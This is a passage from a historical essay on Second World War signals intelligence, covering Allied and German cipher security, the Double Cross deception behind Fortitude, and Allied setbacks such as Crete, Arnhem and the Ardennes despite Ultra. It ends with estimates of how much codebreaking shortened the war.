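28 × 26 × 24 × 22 × 20 = 7,687,680

possible arrangements, compared with 60 for the German army's Enigma. Bletchley's success against Enigma probably encouraged the British to keep improving their own machine.

The Germans captured a Typex without its wheels in 1940, along with about two months of keys for one network. Erskine writes that several German agencies later attacked the cipher and made little progress. An Italian naval officer said that neither Germany nor Italy had made much attempt to break it before September 1943. If he was right, Typex's record is weaker evidence of its strength, because few people had tried to break it.

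The American machine, known to the army as SIGABA and to the navy as ECM, had extra wheels that controlled which of the enciphering wheels moved at each keystroke. Britain and the United States could also communicate through a linked system, the Combined Cipher Machine. The Army Security Agency found no sign that the Germans had broken either one. The Germans did read between 10 and 30 percent of the messages they intercepted from the M-209, a small American field machine, but usually too late to act on them. In Sicily they captured a month's keys two weeks after the Americans began using them, and read every message on that network for the rest of the month.

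Typex could protect only the commands that had it, and factories had built just 2,300 by the end of 1942, while Germany already had about 10,000 Enigmas when the war began. In 1941 and 1942 the British army in the Middle East had none for operational messages. Typex weighed about 55 kilograms, more than four times as much as Enigma, which made it too heavy for mobile units. Most of Germany's valuable successes came from the codebooks that the British had to keep using instead.

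### Why German codebreaking achieved less

Germany had about 30,000 people in six main codebreaking organizations, while Britain and the United States together had more than 60,000. The German army, navy and air force each had its own codebreaking service. The other three organizations, which belonged to the armed forces high command, the Foreign Office and Göring's "Research Bureau", all worked on diplomatic messages. The air force's codebreakers gradually lost close contact with the others, according to *German Cryptologic Effort*, an NSA article. According to *Volume 8 Miscellaneous*, part of the Army Security Agency's study, the Germans and Italians distrusted each other.

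These divisions mattered less against codebooks than against machines. A few hundred people could break No. 3 if they had enough messages, and B-Dienst sensibly concentrated on convoys. To attack Typex or SIGABA, Germany would probably have had to pool its mathematicians and build special equipment, as the British did for Enigma. German success with codebooks was also easier to end, because the Allies could replace the books. The US Navy estimated that B-Dienst needed five to seven months to make good progress with a new one, and that it depended on luck and Allied mistakes.

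### Who had the advantage?

In the Atlantic, each side's reading of the other's messages changed several times.

| Period | Allies reading Atlantic U-boat messages | B-Dienst reading the convoy cipher |
|---|---|---|
| June 1941 to January 1942 | Yes | In part, from December |
| February to mid-December 1942 | No | Much of it, often late |
| Mid-December 1942 to early February 1943 | Mostly, often late | No |
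| February to 10 June 1943 | Mostly | Yes, sometimes 10 to 20 hours ahead |
| After 10 June 1943 | Mostly, and usually within a day from September | Little or none |

Bletchley got back into Shark on 13 December 1942, and two days later the British changed the indicators of No. 3, which stopped B-Dienst from reading it. Sinkings fell after both events. Historians usually credit the Shark decrypts, but the U-boats were also losing their own information about convoys, so estimates of the shipping that Ultra saved that winter probably include some that the new indicators saved.

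The Army Security Agency blames the huge shipping losses of 1942 and early 1943 largely on the German reading of No. 3, and calls this perhaps the most disastrous German codebreaking success for the Allies. It does not separate the effect of that success from the effects of the loss of Shark, the larger U-boat fleet or the unprotected ships off the American coast. The spring of 1943 is a better test of how much the decrypts could do by themselves. According to the US Navy's history, German information from decrypts had never been better than in May, yet the U-boats were defeated that month. In the operation against convoy HX 239, the Germans used a decrypted meeting point for stragglers and lost at least six boats. U-boat Command could find convoys, but its boats could no longer attack them without heavy losses.

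In North Africa the Germans were at least as well informed as the British until the summer of 1942. Hinsley dates the change to June, when Bletchley began reading Rommel's main army keys promptly. This gave the British their best information. Fellers's messages, which had been Rommel's best source, stopped at the end of the same month.

The Allies had a large overall advantage only from the middle of 1943. By then they were reading messages between Berlin and its army commands, while the Germans had little beyond field codes, merchant signals and traffic patterns. The US Navy found no sign that Germany ever had reliable advance information about a major Allied landing from the sea.

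Unlike the Germans, the Allies also learned from decrypts when their own ciphers had been broken. B-Dienst read the Admiralty's daily estimate of U-boat positions on most days from February 1942 to June 1943. For the last six months, the estimate drew partly on Enigma decrypts, but the British had disguised them well enough that the Germans did not recognize their own messages.

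## How did decrypts show that deception was working?

The British controlled Germany's spies in Britain and used them to send false reports. They read German messages to find out whether the Germans believed them, and adjusted what the spies sent next. In 1944 they used this method to persuade the German high command that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that a second army was waiting to cross to Calais. Strong German forces stayed near Calais for weeks, though the Germans had other reasons for keeping them there.

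### How MI5 took over the German spies

The first double agent was Arthur Owens, a Welsh-born electrical engineer whom MI5 called Snow. He had spied for the Abwehr, German military intelligence, before he began working for the British. The Abwehr gave him a transmitter and told new spies to contact him, so he could hand them over to MI5. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, counts 21 spies whom Germany sent ahead of its planned invasion. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself. MI5 persuaded many captured spies to keep reporting to Germany under its control. Andrew, in *MI5 in World War II*, puts the number of these double agents at 120.

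A double agent had to send a good deal of true information, or the Germans would have stopped trusting him. From January 1941 a committee chaired by J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, met every week to decide what the agents could give away. Its members called it the Twenty Committee, because twenty in Roman numerals is XX, a double cross.

Snow's transmitter also helped the codebreakers. His contacts with the Abwehr's station in Hamburg revealed its frequencies, its transmission hours and how it headed its messages, so the British could pick out messages to other spies. By April 1940, according to HistoryNet, Bletchley was beginning to read these messages, which the Abwehr enciphered by hand. In 1941 the committee regularly learned from the decrypts that a new spy was on his way.

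Abwehr stations abroad used Enigma for their reports to Berlin. Dillwyn Knox broke this version of the machine late in 1941, and Bletchley called the decrypts ISK, after him. MI5 helped its double agents write their reports, so if the Abwehr's Madrid station repeated one to Berlin, Bletchley could use the known text as a crib to help break the message.

Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claims that MI5 "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". The best evidence was that messages to Berlin contained the double agents' reports but almost nothing from anyone else in Britain. Even so, MI5 took a long time to believe it. One recruit had orders to take late breakfasts at a London hotel until a German contact approached him, which suggested that other spies were at large. MI5 therefore checked every false report against what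 an unknown spy might be telling Berlin, and Masterman later regretted the chances it missed by being so cautious. After the war, the Allies searched the German records and found nothing that cast doubt on the claim.

But MI5 did not control every report about Britain. A man in Lisbon whom the British called Ostro sent the Abwehr reports from imaginary agents in England. The Twenty Committee feared that he might happen to guess that the Allies would land in Normandy. It tried several times to get rid of him, but failed.

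### Following a lie to Berlin

Tavares calls the system a "closed loop". It had four steps:

1. The planners chose a false story, and the committee approved the details that each agent would report.
2. The agent sent his report to his German case officer by radio or in secret ink.
3. The case officer radioed it to Berlin, and Bletchley read his message.
4. Later decrypts revealed whether the Germans believed the story, wanted more details or acted on it. The planners then developed the story, changed it or dropped it.

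An early example came from Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who was deceiving the Germans before he had any help from MI5. The British had turned him away when he offered to spy for them in 1941. He then persuaded the Abwehr in Madrid to send him to London, but went only as far as Lisbon, where he made up reports using a guidebook and some reference works. Decrypts showed that the Abwehr increasingly trusted this agent, whom the British could not yet identify. They also showed the U-boat command preparing to intercept a large convoy from Liverpool to Malta that did not exist. When Pujol finally reached an MI6 officer and showed him the message about the convoy, the British realised he was the agent. They brought him to London in April 1942 and gave him the codename Garbo.

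Garbo worked with an MI5 officer, Tomás Harris. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, they invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each. The sub-agents took the blame when a report turned out to be wrong.

By early 1944 Masterman and his colleagues were reviewing each agent's standing in Berlin almost daily. That January they were unsure whether to use Brutus, a Polish air force officer whom the Germans had captured and recruited. Decrypts showed that the Germans did not distrust him, so the British gave him a major part in the plan for the invasion.

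### The army group opposite Calais

The Allies could not hide that they were going to invade France. By the spring of 1944, their preparations and the range of their fighters made it obvious that they would land somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. The deception plan, Fortitude South, was therefore meant to make the Germans expect the landing later than it would come, and towards the eastern end of that coast. After the Normandy landing, it was meant to convince them that a heavier attack would follow near Calais.

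The threat to Calais came from the First United States Army Group, or FUSAG, supposedly waiting in Kent and Essex under General George Patton. It combined the real US Third Army, which would leave for France some weeks after the first landings, with formations that did not exist. MI5 counts 11 imaginary divisions with 150,000 men. Radio operators transmitted the signals that such an army would have sent, and the Allies set out dummy landing craft.

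The agents mostly reported where units and headquarters were, and left German staff officers to draw the conclusion. Tate, an agent who supposedly worked on farms, sent the railway timetable for moving FUSAG to its ports, which he claimed to have got from a clerk at Ashford. Treasure, who spent her weekends in Bristol, reported seeing hardly any troops in the south-west, where the real invasion force was gathering. When real divisions that the agents had reported appeared in Normandy, the Germans could confirm from prisoners that those reports were right, which gave them more reason to believe in the divisions reported to be still in England.

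The British nearly lost this whole network a month before the invasion. An Abwehr officer whom they called Artist had been helping them from Lisbon, and he knew enough to expose Garbo. Early in May the Germans tricked him into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. MI5 had to stop using Tricycle, one of its two most trusted agents, because Artist had worked closely with him. The British saw no sign that the Germans had learned about the other agents, and carried on.

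### Ōshima's report and Garbo's message

The most encouraging decrypt before the invasion came from Hiroshi Ōshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, whose reports to Tokyo the Allies could read because they had broken the Purple cipher. In late May, Hitler told Ōshima that he expected the invasion near Calais. According to Unseen Histories' *Double Crossing Hitler*, Hitler added that he would not move troops away from there even if a preliminary attack came in Normandy or Brittany. The article dates the conversation to 27 May, while Friends of the Intelligence Corps Museum's *Oshima in Berlin* gives 29 May. If Hitler meant what he said, he already accepted what the Allies wanted him to believe after the landings, that the main attack would still come near Calais.

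The Allies arranged for Garbo to warn Madrid at 3 a.m. on 6 June that troops were leaving for France, too late for the warning to harm the invasion. The German operator missed the appointment. Garbo complained angrily, and the Germans trusted him more than ever.

Garbo sent his most important message on 9 June. He claimed that he had just met all his agents and that the Allies had 75 divisions in Britain on D-Day, when the real number was about 50. He pointed out that no FUSAG unit was fighting in Normandy and argued that the landing there must be a diversion before the main attack near Calais. He asked Madrid to pass this to the high command urgently.

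Nigel West, one of the historians quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, says the message took 122 minutes to transmit. Another, Terry Crowdy, thinks this should have made the Germans suspicious, since British agents in Europe had orders to stay on the air for less than five minutes. A genuine spy who transmitted for two hours would have given British direction finders plenty of time to locate him.

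Madrid passed Garbo's report to Berlin, which replied on 11 June that all his reports of the past week had been "confirmed without exception and are to be described as especially valuable". This reply is much better evidence that German intelligence believed him than the decrypt of Madrid's message, which BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* reproduces and treats as proof. By itself, Madrid's message proves only that Madrid thought the report worth sending. Japan's military attaché in Berlin had also told Tokyo on 9 June that a separate army group on England's south-east coast would probably land around Calais and Dunkirk.

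These messages were especially important because Bletchley could read little of the German army's traffic that week. It temporarily could not read the teleprinter link to the command in France, and according to Hinsley it did not read the army's new Enigma keys regularly until 17 June. The Allies could therefore learn Berlin's opinion of Garbo more easily than its orders to its divisions.

### Which divisions stayed near Calais

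On 8 June the German high command authorised sending the 1st SS Panzer Division and forces from the Fifteenth Army, which guarded the Calais coast, to Normandy, according to Thames & Hudson's *GARBO*. Masterman writes that after Garbo's message the next day, the 1st SS Panzer Division moved from Turnhout to Ghent, in Belgium, and the 116th Panzer Division, which had been north-west of Paris, received orders to go to the Somme. Both were now closer to Calais. The 85th Infantry Division had been about to leave, apparently for Normandy, when its orders were cancelled.

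The estimates of how many divisions stayed near Calais differ widely.

| Source | German forces near Calais | How long they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Masterman | About seven divisions that the Allies had expected to go to Normandy | Two weeks after D-Day |
| General Alfred Jodl of the high command, in newspaper reports cited by Masterman | 15 divisions | Not given |
| MI5 | Two armoured and 19 infantry divisions | Through July and August |

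Masterman's figure is the best guide to what deception might have achieved, because he counts only divisions that might have moved. The larger totals probably include troops who would have guarded that coast anyway. But the Germans kept believing in FUSAG for much longer than two weeks. The Japanese military attaché in Stockholm reported only on 25 October that the Allies had broken it up.

### How much of this was due to Fortitude?

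Hitler already had good reasons to defend Calais. It offered the shortest crossing, and he had long thought it the most likely place for a landing. *What's the context* (2014), an article by British government historians, quotes his directive of November 1943, which ordered reinforcements especially for the places from which Germany would bombard England. Jodl later said that protecting these weapon sites was one reason for keeping 15 divisions there. Bacon, in *Second World War Deception*, recommends building a deception on what the enemy already believes. Such a story is easier to plant, but it is harder for historians to tell how much difference it made.

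German intelligence had also exaggerated the number of Allied troops. At the beginning of June, according to Warfare History Network, the branch that studied the Western armies reported 89 Allied divisions in Britain, when there were 45. A German map of 15 May, which the Allies later captured in Italy, followed the false order of battle that Garbo and Brutus had supplied, so the article goes too far in saying that the branch's head, Colonel von Roenne, made the report up entirely. But FUSAG's 11 imaginary divisions account for only a quarter of the 44 extra ones in his count. Garbo's claim of 75 divisions was lower than the German figure, so it cannot have convinced Berlin that the Allies had an army to spare.

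The Germans' fear of a landing at Calais varied, however. WW2 Days' *Operation Fortitude Deception Ready for Live Testing* records that on 10 and 22 May Hitler and the high command considered Normandy the most likely target. This fits the decrypts, which Hinsley says showed reinforcements going to Normandy in the second half of May. Fortitude did not prevent those moves. The Germans were still very unsure where and when the invasion would come, which may explain why Hitler sounded so certain about Calais a few days later.

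This weakens the claim in *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude* (Maxmin, 2016) that the deception was why the Allies lost far fewer men on D-Day than they had expected. The evidence that the deception helped is much stronger for the days afterwards. By then the Germans could see a large army ashore in Normandy, and unless they expected a second landing, they should have sent everything they could spare against it. They began to do so on 8 June but changed their minds after Garbo's message.

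Even this does not prove that Garbo alone changed the Germans' minds. Four weeks after the landings, MI5 reported to Churchill that the Germans had stopped or recalled divisions because of a possible threat to Calais. The agents, false radio signals and heavy bombing around Calais had all contributed to that threat. Masterman thought it pointless to ask whether the agents had supported the radio deception or the other way round. Campbell's *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* reports a consensus among historians that the invasion's deception plans could not have succeeded without Ultra. It also cites Eisenhower's view that the Germans lost in Normandy because they lacked infantry, while a large German army sat north of the Seine.

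Fortitude probably prolonged a fear the Germans already had, past the point when the Normandy landings should have ended it. Nobody can measure how many days or divisions this gained, because that depends on how long Hitler would have waited anyway.

### What the planners would have lacked without decrypts

If the Germans had discovered that an agent was lying, they could have taken his reports to mean the opposite and concluded that the Allies would land in Normandy. The planners were so afraid of this that at one point they wanted to use only Garbo's network.

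Some invented numbers show what a check was worth. Suppose there is a four in five chance that the Germans trust an agent. A false report gains the Allies 1 point if they do, and costs 5 if they do not. Without any way to check, using him is worth

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2,

so the planners should leave him out. If decrypts reliably reveal whether the Germans trust him, the planners can use him only when they do, and gain 0.8 points on average.

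MI5 could also judge an agent by the questions the Germans asked him, the money they paid him and what their officers told him when they met in neutral countries. But this evidence came mainly from the German officers who ran him, and they could believe in an agent whom Berlin ignored. Deutsch's claim that Double Cross would have been "inconceivable" without Ultra is too strong for its beginnings, since MI5 was already running Snow before Bletchley could read much German traffic. The claim is more convincing for 1944, when the planners had to know what the high command believed.

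Masterman could not explain any of this when he wrote his report in the summer of 1945. According to Deutsch, even secret documents could not mention Ultra, because many intelligence officers who might read them did not know of it. Masterman wrote instead that "secret sources" had revealed what the Germans thought of Brutus and the others. He also quoted the Japanese attaché's message of 9 June without explaining how the British had got it. Campbell points out that when the report came out in 1972, a careful reader could infer that the system had some reliable means of verification.

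By 1943 Anthony Blunt and the other Cambridge spies, who were Soviet agents in Britain, had sent Moscow so much information that Soviet intelligence wrongly suspected a British deception. According to Andrew, it did not accept that the information was genuine until a few months before D-Day.

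## Why were there defeats and surprises despite Ultra?

The Allies sometimes lost battles even though they had read the enemy's plans. They lost Crete in May 1941 although their commander there had an outline of the German attack. In September 1944 they sent a division to Arnhem despite decrypts showing German armour there, and they lost most of the division. That December the Germans surprised them completely in the Ardennes.

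The defeats and surprises had four kinds of cause. In some cases the Allies lacked the forces to act on what they knew. In others the Germans had sent nothing important by radio. Sometimes the Allies had the right message but misjudged what it meant. And by late 1944 some of them relied so heavily on decrypts that they took the absence of a warning in them as a sign of safety.

### Rommel disobeys his orders

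General Erwin Rommel arrived in Libya in February 1941 with a small German force to help the Italians. His superiors told him to wait for more tanks before he began a major offensive. The British wrongly assumed that he would obey, but he attacked at the end of March and reached the Egyptian frontier by mid-April. Deutsch blames such surprises on Rommel himself, who "did not always obey orders" that Ultra had recorded accurately, and who also dropped his own announced plans when he saw a better opportunity.

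This explains Rommel's first offensive better than his later ones. Bletchley lost the German army's keys in North Africa in December 1941, and the next month he surprised the British again. According to Hinsley, decrypts gave a month's warning that Rommel would attack at Gazala that May, but no information about how. Even in the spring of 1941, the codebreakers were reading only the German air force's Enigma, so they saw little of what Rommel's own headquarters was sending.

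Analysts learned with experience to allow for the sender's character. Deutsch's examples are Göring, who never understated what his air force could do, and Rommel, who never exaggerated his resources.

### What Freyberg knew on Crete

Major-General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the New Zealand Division, took charge of the defence of Crete on 30 April 1941. He had about 42,000 men, many of whom had just escaped from the defeat in Greece. The Germans began landing by parachute and glider on 20 May, and by 1 June the British had evacuated as many of the defenders as they could.

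*The Battle of Crete 1941* (Lenihan, 2016) reproduces the most important signals. One of 6 May listed the stages of the attack: parachutists would seize the airfields at Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo, fighters and dive-bombers would fly in, more troops would land by aircraft, and others would come by sea. A correction the next day changed "third mountain regiment" to "three mountain regiments". On 13 May Freyberg received a long summary that put the invading force at 30,000 to 35,000 men, including 12,000 parachutists and 10,000 men arriving by sea.

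The Germans actually landed about 22,000 men, all by air. Only two battalions set out by sea, mostly in small Greek sailing vessels with engines, and the Royal Navy destroyed or scattered both flotillas.

Freyberg could not tell how reliable each part of these signals was. Some sentences came straight from German messages, while others were estimates by intelligence officers in London. Ralph Bennett wrote some of the signals as an army officer in Hut 3, the Bletchley section that translated and explained army and air force decrypts. He later described everyone involved as "fumbling in the dark". The summary also predicted that the 22nd Division would arrive by air and listed the mountain troops separately. The Germans had replaced the 22nd with the 5th Mountain Division, but according to Weapons and Warfare, Freyberg's staff concluded that the mountain troops must be coming by sea.

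### Did Freyberg misread the signals, or was he forbidden to act?

The historian Antony Beevor argued in 1991 that Freyberg had misunderstood Ultra and prepared for the wrong attack, with too many troops on the coast and too few at Maleme. His best evidence is a signal of 21 May, the second day of the battle, which mentioned an air landing to attack the town of Canea and a landing from small ships. Freyberg seems to have concluded that the ships would land at Canea too, and he issued orders to meet them. Geoffrey Cox, a New Zealander who had worked in intelligence on Crete, conceded that Freyberg had probably misread the signal but denied that this had changed the plan for a counter-attack at Maleme.

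Freyberg's son Paul gave a different explanation in *The truth about Crete*, a 1991 letter to *The Spectator*. He wrote that his father knew by 11 May that the first assault would come entirely by air, and wanted to move troops from the beaches to the airfields. General Wavell, the commander-in-chief in the Middle East, forbade this because the information came from Ultra alone. When Freyberg protested, Wavell replied on 13 May that the authorities in England would sooner lose Crete than endanger the secret.

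Paul Freyberg heard this from his father shortly before the general died in 1963. He also cited a letter from Wavell dated 8 May, but as proof of a different point, that Wavell had told the general about Ultra. Bliss (2006), in *The Fall of Crete 1941*, notes that recipients destroyed such papers after reading them, so nobody can confirm or refute the exchange. Lenihan finds the son persuasive because the official inquiry into the battle, at his father's prompting, mentioned a different deployment at Maleme that the general never carried out.

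Freyberg's messages from the time are hard to reconcile with the story. Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, quotes a signal to Churchill in which Freyberg said he was "not in the least anxious about airborne attack". On 16 May, three days after the supposed refusal, he told Wavell that with the navy's help he trusted Crete would be held. Freyberg had little reason to hide any doubts from Wavell if he had just warned him that the island would fall. Also on 16 May, he circulated a report so close to the Ultra summary that Bennett later found it alarming. Bennett also pointed out that General Wilson had used Ultra without cover in Greece only weeks earlier.

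Even if Wavell did forbid the move, secrecy explains only part of the weakness at Maleme. British commanders on Crete had been naming the airfields as likely targets since November 1940, months before any decrypt mentioned the island. More troops beside an airfield would not have seemed odd to German airmen. Freyberg ordered a stronger defence at Maleme on 3 May, but Stubbs writes that Freyberg's subordinates made no significant changes before the attack. Of the 7,702 New Zealanders in the Maleme sector, only 620 were defending the airfield directly.

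Nobody held the nearly dry riverbed just west of the runway, where German troops could land and assemble out of range. On 13 May Freyberg rejected a proposal to fill the gap with Greek soldiers from Kastelli, fifteen miles away. Historians have suggested that he wanted to protect the source or the coast, or thought it was too late to move them. The decision helped at Kastelli, where the Greeks killed or captured all 72 paratroopers who landed nearby on the first day.

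### Why Crete fell

The defenders of Crete had lost most of their heavy weapons, vehicles and radios in Greece. Freyberg's staff and his strongest brigade had sailed on to Egypt the day before he took command. At the end of April the RAF had seven Hurricane fighters on the island, including one that pilots took turns flying despite a ten-inch hole through the main support of a wing. Bliss estimates that the Germans had thirty aircraft for every British one. By the day of the invasion, the navy could operate north of Crete only at night.

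But the Germans came close to losing. They suffered more than 1,800 casualties on the first day and failed to take any of the three airfields. That night the New Zealanders withdrew from the hill above Maleme because they mistakenly thought they were too weak to hold it. General Kurt Student, who commanded the invasion, said after the war that an organized counter-attack that night or the next morning would probably have succeeded, because his men were exhausted and short of ammunition.

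Ultra did not help Freyberg see this opportunity, because none of the decrypts from those two days revealed how badly the Germans had suffered. Early in the afternoon of 21 May, Bletchley told Cairo that the Germans believed they could use the Maleme airfield, and noted that Freyberg had not been informed. German transport aircraft were soon landing there at about twenty an hour.

The services' joint inquiry concluded that Britain would have needed at least six fighter squadrons to defend Crete, and perhaps more. Stubbs, a retired RAF officer who thinks the army made the airmen scapegoats, objects that nobody regarded fighters as essential until after the defeat. But that may be only because Churchill and Freyberg had underestimated the German air force. Better positions or a prompt counter-attack might have saved Maleme for a time, but the garrison would still have had to bring in supplies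 by sea under German air attack. The lack of aircraft therefore probably mattered more than anything Freyberg misread. Bennett concluded that "force as well as foreknowledge is needed to win battles". Hinsley recalled in 1993 that people at Bletchley had felt strongly that the commanders had misused their work on Crete, but he said they were possibly wrong.

### The armour at Arnhem

Operation Market Garden, Field Marshal Montgomery's plan for September 1944, was to land three airborne divisions along a road through the Netherlands. They would seize the bridges, the last over the Rhine at Arnhem, while British tanks drove up the road to join them. Early that month, decrypts showed that the Germans had ordered the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions to rest and re-equip in the Arnhem area. The British 1st Airborne Division still landed there on 17 September.

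SHAEF, the Allied supreme headquarters in Europe, and Montgomery's headquarters both had this information. General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, was worried enough to visit Montgomery and suggest a stronger force for Arnhem, but Montgomery dismissed the idea. The commander of the 1st Airborne Division was too junior to see Ultra. Major Brian Urquhart, an intelligence officer at the airborne corps headquarters, reached the same conclusion as Bedell Smith from Dutch resistance reports and air photographs, and his superiors sent him on sick leave.

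The planners had some reason to discount the two SS divisions. Both had lost most of their tanks and men in Normandy, and the German army in the west seemed close to collapse. The Allies had prepared one airborne operation after another that summer and cancelled each as their armies overran the objectives. V-2 rockets fired from the Netherlands had begun to hit London on 8 September, which gave the British another reason to hurry.

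But airborne troops carry few weapons that can stop a tank, so even the remnants of an armoured division were dangerous to them. The Allies had too few aircraft to land the whole division at once, and the troops came down several miles from the bridge. One battalion and some smaller units reached the northern end and held it for more than three days, but the tanks coming up the road never got through. Of the roughly 10,000 men who fought north of the Rhine, about 2,400 came back. The intelligence was accurate, but the commanders who had it judged the divisions too weak to matter. They had also left so little margin in their plan that a moderately strong opponent could defeat it.

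### Silence before the Ardennes

On 16 December 1944 three German armies attacked a thinly held part of the American front in Belgium and Luxembourg. Hitler had forbidden the attacking formations to use their radios, so their orders travelled by telephone line and courier. EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025) describes the other precautions in the Eifel, the wooded region where the Germans assembled. Units moved only at night and hid their vehicles in small villages. Soldiers could not light cooking fires or walk in the streets by day. Security patrols enforced these rules and could dismiss a commander on the spot.

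The German air force and railways could not prepare for the attack without using their radios. Air force decrypts showed fighter units moving to airfields in the west and preparing to support ground troops. They also contained requests for fighter cover where troop trains were unloading, and repeated, urgent orders to photograph the crossings of the Meuse, the river behind the American line. Railway decrypts revealed heavy military traffic towards the front. Another warning came from Ambassador Ōshima, who had reported to Tokyo in September that Hitler was planning a large offensive in the west for some time after the beginning of November.

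Allied intelligence officers knew that the Germans were holding back a panzer army. They generally thought it would counter-attack near Aachen when the Allies crossed the river Roer. That would have been the sensible way to use it, and they assumed that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, a cautious professional, was making the decisions. But the plan was Hitler's, and the Allies had misjudged their opponent, as they had with Rommel in 1941.

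At least one officer worked out where the attack would come. Shaplin (2019) reproduces Beevor's account of Colonel Dickson, the intelligence chief of the US First Army, who at first expected an attack near Aachen. On 14 December he heard from a woman who had seen troops and bridging equipment in the Eifel, and he became certain the Germans would attack in the Ardennes. His counterpart at the army group above him, who disliked him, rejected this as a hunch. The next day Dickson received orders to take leave in Paris.

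### Bletchley's post-mortem

British intelligence examined the failure while the fighting was still going on. The *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes*, now in The National Archives at Kew, is dated 28 December. The head of MI6 submitted it to the director of military intelligence. The report found that Ultra had given clear warning of an offensive and some notice of its timing, but no unmistakable evidence of its place or full scale. Winterbotham was therefore wrong to write in *The Ultra Secret* that neither Bletchley nor anyone else had had any evidence of the attack.

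The report also warned against relying too much on decrypts. After years of success, officers had begun to wait for Ultra to confirm other evidence, or to doubt that something would happen because no decrypt had mentioned it. Bletchley had an interest in showing that others had missed the warnings, but its own staff had contributed to the failure. Peter Calvocoressi, who headed Hut 3's air intelligence section and helped to write the report, later told a colleague that Hut 3 had suspected an attack from the railway traffic and other signs. According to the recollection published by siginthistorian (2025), Hut 3 did not tell SHAEF because it thought its job was to explain German messages and leave broad conclusions to officers who saw all the evidence. SHAEF did not draw the conclusion either.

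How much an analyst should infer from silence depends on how likely the enemy is to use his radio. An analyst might put the chance of a large attack at 20 percent and expect decrypts to reveal nine out of ten such attacks in advance. If he then sees no sign of an attack, he should lower his estimate to about 2 percent. But if the enemy has banned the use of radio, so that decrypts would reveal only one attack in ten, the same silence should lower it only to about 18 percent. The Allies reasoned as if decrypts would reveal most attacks, even though the enemy's radio ban meant they would reveal few.

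Deutsch goes further, arguing that the silence "ought in itself to have been ample warning". If silence is twice as likely before an attack as at other times, it should raise the estimated chance of an attack from 20 to 33 percent. That is a good reason to send out more patrols and reconnaissance flights, but it is far from ample warning. By December the Germans were also using their own telephone network again, which gave their armies a reason to use the radio less even if they were not planning an attack.

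### What more codebreaking could have prevented

Better codebreaking would have helped with only some of these failures.

| Cause | Main examples | Would more decrypts have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little force | Crete, and partly Arnhem | Very little |
| Silence at the source | The U-boat blackout of 1942, the Ardennes | Yes against the U-boats, but the German armies in the Ardennes sent almost nothing to decrypt |
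| Misreading | Rommel in 1941, the threat to Crete from the sea, the SS divisions at Arnhem | Only if they settled what the earlier ones meant |
| Dependence on decrypts | The Ardennes | Probably not, since success had created the habit |

Ultra could also leave small but serious gaps in otherwise excellent intelligence. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies estimated the identity and location of 58 German divisions in the west, and Hinsley finds only two errors that mattered. The Allies knew that the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the Caen area but not exactly where it was. Hinsley considers this gap the decisive reason they failed to take the city in the first two days. They also did not expect the 352nd Infantry Division to be on the coast, where it held up the troops on Omaha and Gold beaches.

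The British failure to stop Rommel's retreat to Tunisia after the battle of Alamein in late 1942 fits none of the four causes well. The Eighth Army had about five times his strength in tanks and aircraft, and a continuous stream of decrypts about his condition. Hinsley, who had the records of what the army knew, could only call it a wonder that nobody cut Rommel off.

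## How much did codebreaking shorten the war?

The usual estimate, two years, comes from Harry Hinsley, who argued that without Ultra the Allies could not have invaded France until 1946. John Ferris, who wrote the authorized history of GCHQ, the agency that grew out of Bletchley Park, thinks several months is more realistic. Neither believes that Ultra won the war. The records show fairly well what commanders did with decrypts, but not how the Allies would have managed without them or how long Germany would have held out against a later invasion.

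Hinsley's own estimates varied. In a 1992 lecture in London he gave no total, but said that without Ultra the invasion would have come two years later. In Cambridge the next year he said that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably four, then ended the same talk by saying two, perhaps three, possibly four. The British Academy records a more modest view, that without Ultra the war would certainly have lasted one year longer and might have lasted two. The four-year figure deserves the least weight, because Hinsley was speaking to non-specialists and, according to *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, a letter to *Cryptologia*, did not know that the talk would be published.

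Hinsley was more consistent about the outcome, telling both audiences that the Allies would have won without Bletchley. Britain survived until June 1941 with little benefit from Ultra, and the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none that he knew of. After the United States entered the war that December, he thought, Germany could not match its three main enemies in the long run. However, BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* reports that the official history of British intelligence, of which he was the main author, called the result uncertain without Bletchley.

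### Two routes to a later invasion

Histories from before the 1970s do not mention Ultra, but the battles and convoys they describe already reflect its effects. To judge its importance, a historian has to work out what would have happened without it. Hinsley called this a difficult exercise, "not to say a dubious one", and tried to limit the guesswork by starting from what the decrypts had done.

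He thought that without Ultra, Britain would have lost Egypt and Malta in 1942. The Allies could still have landed in French North Africa that autumn, but the Mediterranean, which they actually reopened in May 1943, would have stayed closed until at least the summer of 1944, too late for an invasion of France that year. Or they could have abandoned the Mediterranean and prepared to cross the Channel at once, as the Americans had always preferred. In that case, he argued, the U-boats would have prevented them from building up an invasion force in time.

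The estimate of how much Ultra shortened the war depends more on its use against the U-boats than on its use against Rommel, because even if the British had held Egypt without Ultra, the Allies would still have needed to bring an army and its supplies across the Atlantic.

### Would Rommel have reached Cairo?

In the autumn of 1941 the British used decrypts to find Rommel's supply ships, and the share of those that sailed that they sank rose from 20 to 50 percent. Hinsley thinks this probably kept Rommel out of Egypt that year. The greater danger came in the summer of 1942, after Rommel's victory at Gazala. General Claude Auchinleck, the British commander, said at the time that without Ultra, Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo". Early in July, decrypts showed that Rommel's army had asked for maps of the main Egyptian cities and that the Italian navy was preparing to escort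 troop convoys to Egypt. These messages show that the Axis expected to get there, but they don't establish that it could have done so.

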